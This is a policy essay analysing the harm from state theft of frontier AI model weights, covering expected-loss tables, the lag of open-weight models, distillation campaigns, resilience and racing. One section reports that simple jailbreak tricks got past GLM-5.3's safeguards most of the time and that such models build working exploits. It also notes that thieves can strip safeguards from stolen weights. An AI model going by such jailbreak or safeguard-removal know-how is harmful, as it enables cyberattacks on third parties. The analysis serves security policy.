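One of the two main kinds of harm from a theft is that it can give a state an advantage over its rivals, or end an advantage that somebody else had. A state with a better model than its rivals can speed up weapons research or plan operations with a tool they lack. If the rivals all have models as good as the stolen one, the thief only catches up with them.

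A stolen model can also be misused, because the thief can remove its safeguards. If a spy agency uses one to break into a hospital's network, the damage is the same whether one company has such a model or five do. More developers might help a little by giving defenders more models to find flaws with. But defenders need access to a good model, not its weights, and one developer could sell that access to all of them.

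Comparable models also reduce the harm to a country's lead less than the lower-stakes claim suggests, because they may belong to companies in the same country. Suppose the best American model is six months ahead of anything a Chinese agency can use. Stealing it gains the agency six months, whether one American company has such a model or five do. With four domestic competitors, the victim loses less commercially, but the United States still loses its six-month lead. Extra developers reduce that national loss only if they narrow the gap, for example by publishing weights or selling access to models that a rival can imitate.

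### How far the harm has to fall

Suppose a single holder faces a 10 percent yearly risk of theft, and a theft would do 100 units of harm. The expected loss is 10 units a year. With more holders, the chance of at least one theft rises to P, so the expected loss stays at or below 10 units only if the harm per theft falls to 10/P or less.

| Holders and their yearly risks | Chance of at least one theft | Harm per theft at which the expected loss is still 10 |
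|---|---|---|
| One at 10% | 10% | 100 |
| Two at 10%, independent | 19% | 53 |
| Four at 10%, independent | 34.4% | 29 |
| Three at 10% and one at 40%, independent | 56.3% | 18 |
| Three at 10% and one at 40%, nested | 40% | 25 |

With four equally protected holders and independent risks, the harm from a theft has to fall by 71 percent, or by 82 percent if one of the four is poorly protected. These figures count at most one theft a year. If every theft did separate harm, the harm from each would have to fall by 75 percent in the first case and 86 percent in the second.

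Misuse makes these targets hard to reach. If 60 of the original 100 units come from the lost lead and 40 from misuse, four equally protected holders would have an expected loss of 13.8 units, which is worse than 10, even if the three extra developers reduced the lead component to zero. Spreading the models out can break even only if misuse accounts for less than 29 of the 100 units, or less than 18 if one holder is poorly protected. Someone who worries mainly about losing a technological lead can therefore accept the lower-stakes claim more easily than someone who worries mainly about hackers or weapons.

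Models the thief already has reduce both kinds of harm, however many holders there are. Suppose a single holder has a 10 percent chance of being robbed, and a downloadable model cuts the harm of a theft from 100 units to 40. The holder's expected loss falls from 10 to 4. For four equally protected holders to match that, the harm would have to fall from 40 to below 12, the same 71 percent drop they would need without the downloadable model. Good downloadable models are a reason to worry less about any theft, but they are a reason to want more closed holders only if those holders helped bring them about.

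An extra copy of an existing model fails this test unless the copy would be stolen only in cases where the original would be stolen too. If a developer with a 10 percent risk of theft gives its weights to a cloud company with an independent 10 percent risk, the chance of at least one theft rises to 19 percent. The copy adds no competitor, so the harm from a theft stays at 100 and the expected loss rises from 10 to 19.

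### How far behind a state would be without stealing

The leading American developers have comparable models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Epoch AI's index combines many tests into one score. But all three companies keep their weights closed, so the more useful comparison for a thief is between the best closed model and the best one available to download.

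Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap in days, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on a common scale. For each major downloadable model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better downloadable model had come out. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

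The measured gap depends on the test. It looks even smaller on another Artificial Analysis index, where K3.1 Pro scored 55, between GPT-6 Astra at 53 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the real gap is probably larger than public tests show.

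The gap is larger in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. The best downloadable model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. In July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the gap at four to seven months after testing the older GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also ran them on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on the tasks, but on a 32-step network attack it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Barry's October figure comes from a different method, so it does not show that the gap has grown since July.

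| Source | What it compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, general ability, December 2026 | 177 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
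| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Moonshot's caution may be one reason K3.1 Pro is the best downloadable model overall but not the best at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, and deliberately reduced it before release. Anyone with the weights could try to train that ability back in.

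These lags limit what a thief gains from a model the public can already use. A state that stole the best public model in December 2026 would be about three months ahead of the models it could download in general work, and perhaps six or seven months ahead in hacking, minus the time it took to get the stolen model running. China may gain less, since its developers probably have unreleased models better than the ones they publish.

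A lead of a few months can still matter a great deal. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed by an average of four months in early 2026, a difference in ability similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to AISI, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. A theft just after such a jump would be worth much more than one just before it, even if the lag in months were the same.

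### What a thief can already misuse

Some of the misuse that people fear from stolen weights no longer requires a theft. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests done for Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and has an interest in this comparison. But the safety nonprofit SaferAI also found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

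GLM-5.3 is also useful for attacking real software. When a software maker publishes the code for a security fix before users receive it, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits for six releases.

Downloaded models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the closed models it roughly matched. A state attacking many ordinary targets may do nearly as well with the free model, and would need the stolen one mainly for well-defended targets, where the best models have made the most recent progress.

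### What distillation already gives away

Distillation is another alternative to theft. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) had taken billions of tokens of text from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it made developing a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper.

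Some details of the warning are doubtful. Its list of models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled by mid-2025 for R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out later that year. China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations as groundless and called distillation a common practice that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

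The best public figures on distillation come from Anthropic, which alleges at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Alibaba-affiliated operators allegedly accounted for more than 28.8 million of these exchanges, through almost 25,000 accounts, between April 22 and June 5, 2026. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match, so checking accounts one by one would not reveal the campaign.

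The number of exchanges a company had with a model does not show how much it gained from them. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, about an eighth of Alibaba's total, yet Moonshot has the best downloadable model. This comparison is rough because the counts exclude other companies' models and cover different periods. SCSP, a US think tank, accepts that Chinese companies have made real engineering progress and that benchmark scores cannot separate that progress from the effects of distillation.

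Moonshot credits its own design for the success of Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American developers strengthened their defenses against distillation, and treats this as evidence that Chinese models do not depend on it. However, K3.1 Pro is built on K3, which weakens this evidence. The American agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and K3.1 Pro would inherit anything K3 learned from that data.

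If the agencies are right, distillation supports the lower-stakes claim in one respect. They say Chinese companies try to copy the best abilities of each American model, so every new developer that sells access gives those companies another model to learn from and helps them narrow the gap. But distillation works only on requests that the model answers. A developer that blocks requests for exploits also blocks anyone trying to collect exploits as training data, so distillation is probably least useful for the abilities that make a stolen model most dangerous.

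### Preparing for the spread of dangerous models

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the lower-stakes claim further. They argue for making society better able to withstand misuse (resilience) over limiting who can have powerful models (nonproliferation). They think nonproliferation will fail because the knowledge needed to build such models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that trying to enforce it would concentrate AI in a few companies and create single points of failure. They would rather strengthen the defenses an attacker faces after obtaining a model, for example by using AI to find software flaws before attackers do.

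Western intelligence agencies have moved partway toward this view. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organizations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets this advice as an admission that nobody can keep these abilities from people who would misuse them any longer.

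The strongest objection is that resilience takes time to build, and keeping weights secret can provide that time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a similar model without meaningful safeguards became available about five months later. If a state had stolen Mythos Preview in its first week, it could have used many of those flaws before anyone fixed them. But the delay helps only if defenders use it, so secure weights and resilience work better together than alone.

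The events of October 2026 suggest how hard the adjustment will be. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical flaws that some called "Black October" and reports that it strained emergency responders. Lambert takes this as a sign that the system is working. That may be right, but a strained system has less capacity to deal with a stolen model that is several months more advanced. Resilience also differs by field. A software maker can publish a fix within days, while developing and distributing a new vaccine takes much longer.

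### The case for guarding weights anyway

Miles Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that some weights will always be worth protecting because they cost billions of dollars to train, contain sensitive data or perform sensitive tasks. He accepts that many models need no special protection and that know-how is hard to confine, but thinks guarding weights is more realistic. He also thinks that people sometimes overstate the effect of distillation and that an attacker will sometimes still need the real weights.

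Brundage's standard for good security is that stealing a model should be much more expensive than recreating it. But a state can also wait for a comparable model to become downloadable. If a free model will be as good in three months, the state has no reason to spend more on a theft than those three months are worth to it. Moderate protection may then be enough to deter a state that can wait, though a state facing a war or a crisis may not be willing to wait.

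Brundage also says that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, which limits how much a company will sacrifice for security. A company three months ahead that adopts rules slowing its research by half will lose its lead in six months, even without a theft. Such rules would make little sense if only the lead were at stake. They could still be worthwhile if a theft would lead to serious misuse, but a company counts mainly its own losses. Brundage proposes sharing the cost through publicly funded research and freely available designs for secure systems. That would help newcomers most, because they have the least money and experience to develop their own.

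### Whether secure weights encourage a race

A different objection is that better security could make AI development more dangerous. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much by training one, so few would invest. If theft were impossible, whichever company or country first built human-level AI could dominate the others, so everyone would have a strong reason to race. Each step toward better security might therefore make racing more attractive.

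The post raises a problem with this argument. If states can already steal from the leading developers, as the post assumes, investors should be discouraged, yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest funding round. Investors may think theft is less likely than the post suggests. They may also expect to profit anyway, because a spy agency with a stolen model will not take over the developer's customers, and even a few months' revenue from a leading model can be worthwhile.

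Having several comparable developers weakens the racing argument further, because security adds most to the incentive to race when one developer is far ahead. Suppose the value of being first depends only on how long the lead lasts, and a year's lead is worth 100. If a state steals the model after three months, the lead is worth 25. For a developer with no close rivals, perfect security would raise the lead's value from 25 to 100. But if a rival will build an equally good model after four months anyway, perfect security raises it only to 33.

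Poor security can also encourage racing. If a developer expects a rival state to steal whatever it builds, pausing to test a model risks letting the rival push ahead with the stolen copy. Secure weights would let a leading developer use some of its lead for caution, though it might not do so. *Hot Take* leaves out misuse and acknowledges that the case for security is much stronger for anyone worried mainly about misuse.

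### "Not uniquely good"

The experts who asked the Trump administration in June 2026 to lift its order on Anthropic's models argued that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The test results partly support this claim. GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in the same month as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic was not the only company with such a model.

But "not unique" can mean that two companies have a comparable model or that everyone does. GPT-5.5 was a closed model, and its developer could monitor its users. The best downloadable model in AISI's July tests only matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out before the jump. A thief with Mythos weights in June would therefore have had capabilities that no downloadable model offered. By late September, GLM-5.3 was available, which made the experts' argument considerably stronger for Mythos Preview, but not for newer models.

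A claim by US senator Mark Warner suggests how much could have been at stake. The Associated Press reported that Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, said Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The NSA declined to comment, and an official told the AP, more cautiously, that the model had found vulnerabilities. Neither account rules out that another model could have done the same. But the damage from a theft would depend on what the thief could do to those systems, and they would have been no safer if a second American company had an equally good model.

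### Models that no customer has used

All the measured lags compare models that the public can use or download. Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic's August disclosure of Model 2 shows that at least one developer has had an important model that it did not sell. The lag behind such a model is longer. If the private model is six months ahead of its developer's public model, and the public model is three months ahead of the best downloadable one, a thief gains nine months.

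Outsiders also lack the usual alternatives to stealing an internal model. They cannot rent it through a front company, or distill it without being able to query it. Defenders outside the company have not had time to use it to fix their own systems either, so its lead and its potential for misuse are both close to their greatest.

An internal model that speeds up AI research would be worth even more. If it doubled a capable team's rate of progress, its developer would make two years of progress at the old rate over the next year, while a state without the model would make one. A state that stole it on the first day, and had enough chips and researchers to use it, could avoid falling a further year behind. Stolen weights normally reveal little of the know-how used to produce them, but a model that can do research could help the thief work some of it out.

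Older models at other companies do not reduce the harm from the theft of the leader's model. Suppose the leader has an internal model with a 10 percent risk of theft, and its theft would do 100 units of harm. Three followers each face the same risk, but their models are old enough that stealing one or more of them would do only 10 units of harm in total, and none if the thief already has the leader's. If the risks are independent, the followers raise the expected loss from 10 to 12.4.

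The danger is greater if the followers have secret models that are just as good. A thief then has four possible targets, but its own government still has no comparable model and the public has no access to one. The harm of a theft stays near 100, while the chance of one rises to 34.4 percent. The expected loss is therefore about 34, more than three times as high as with a single holder.
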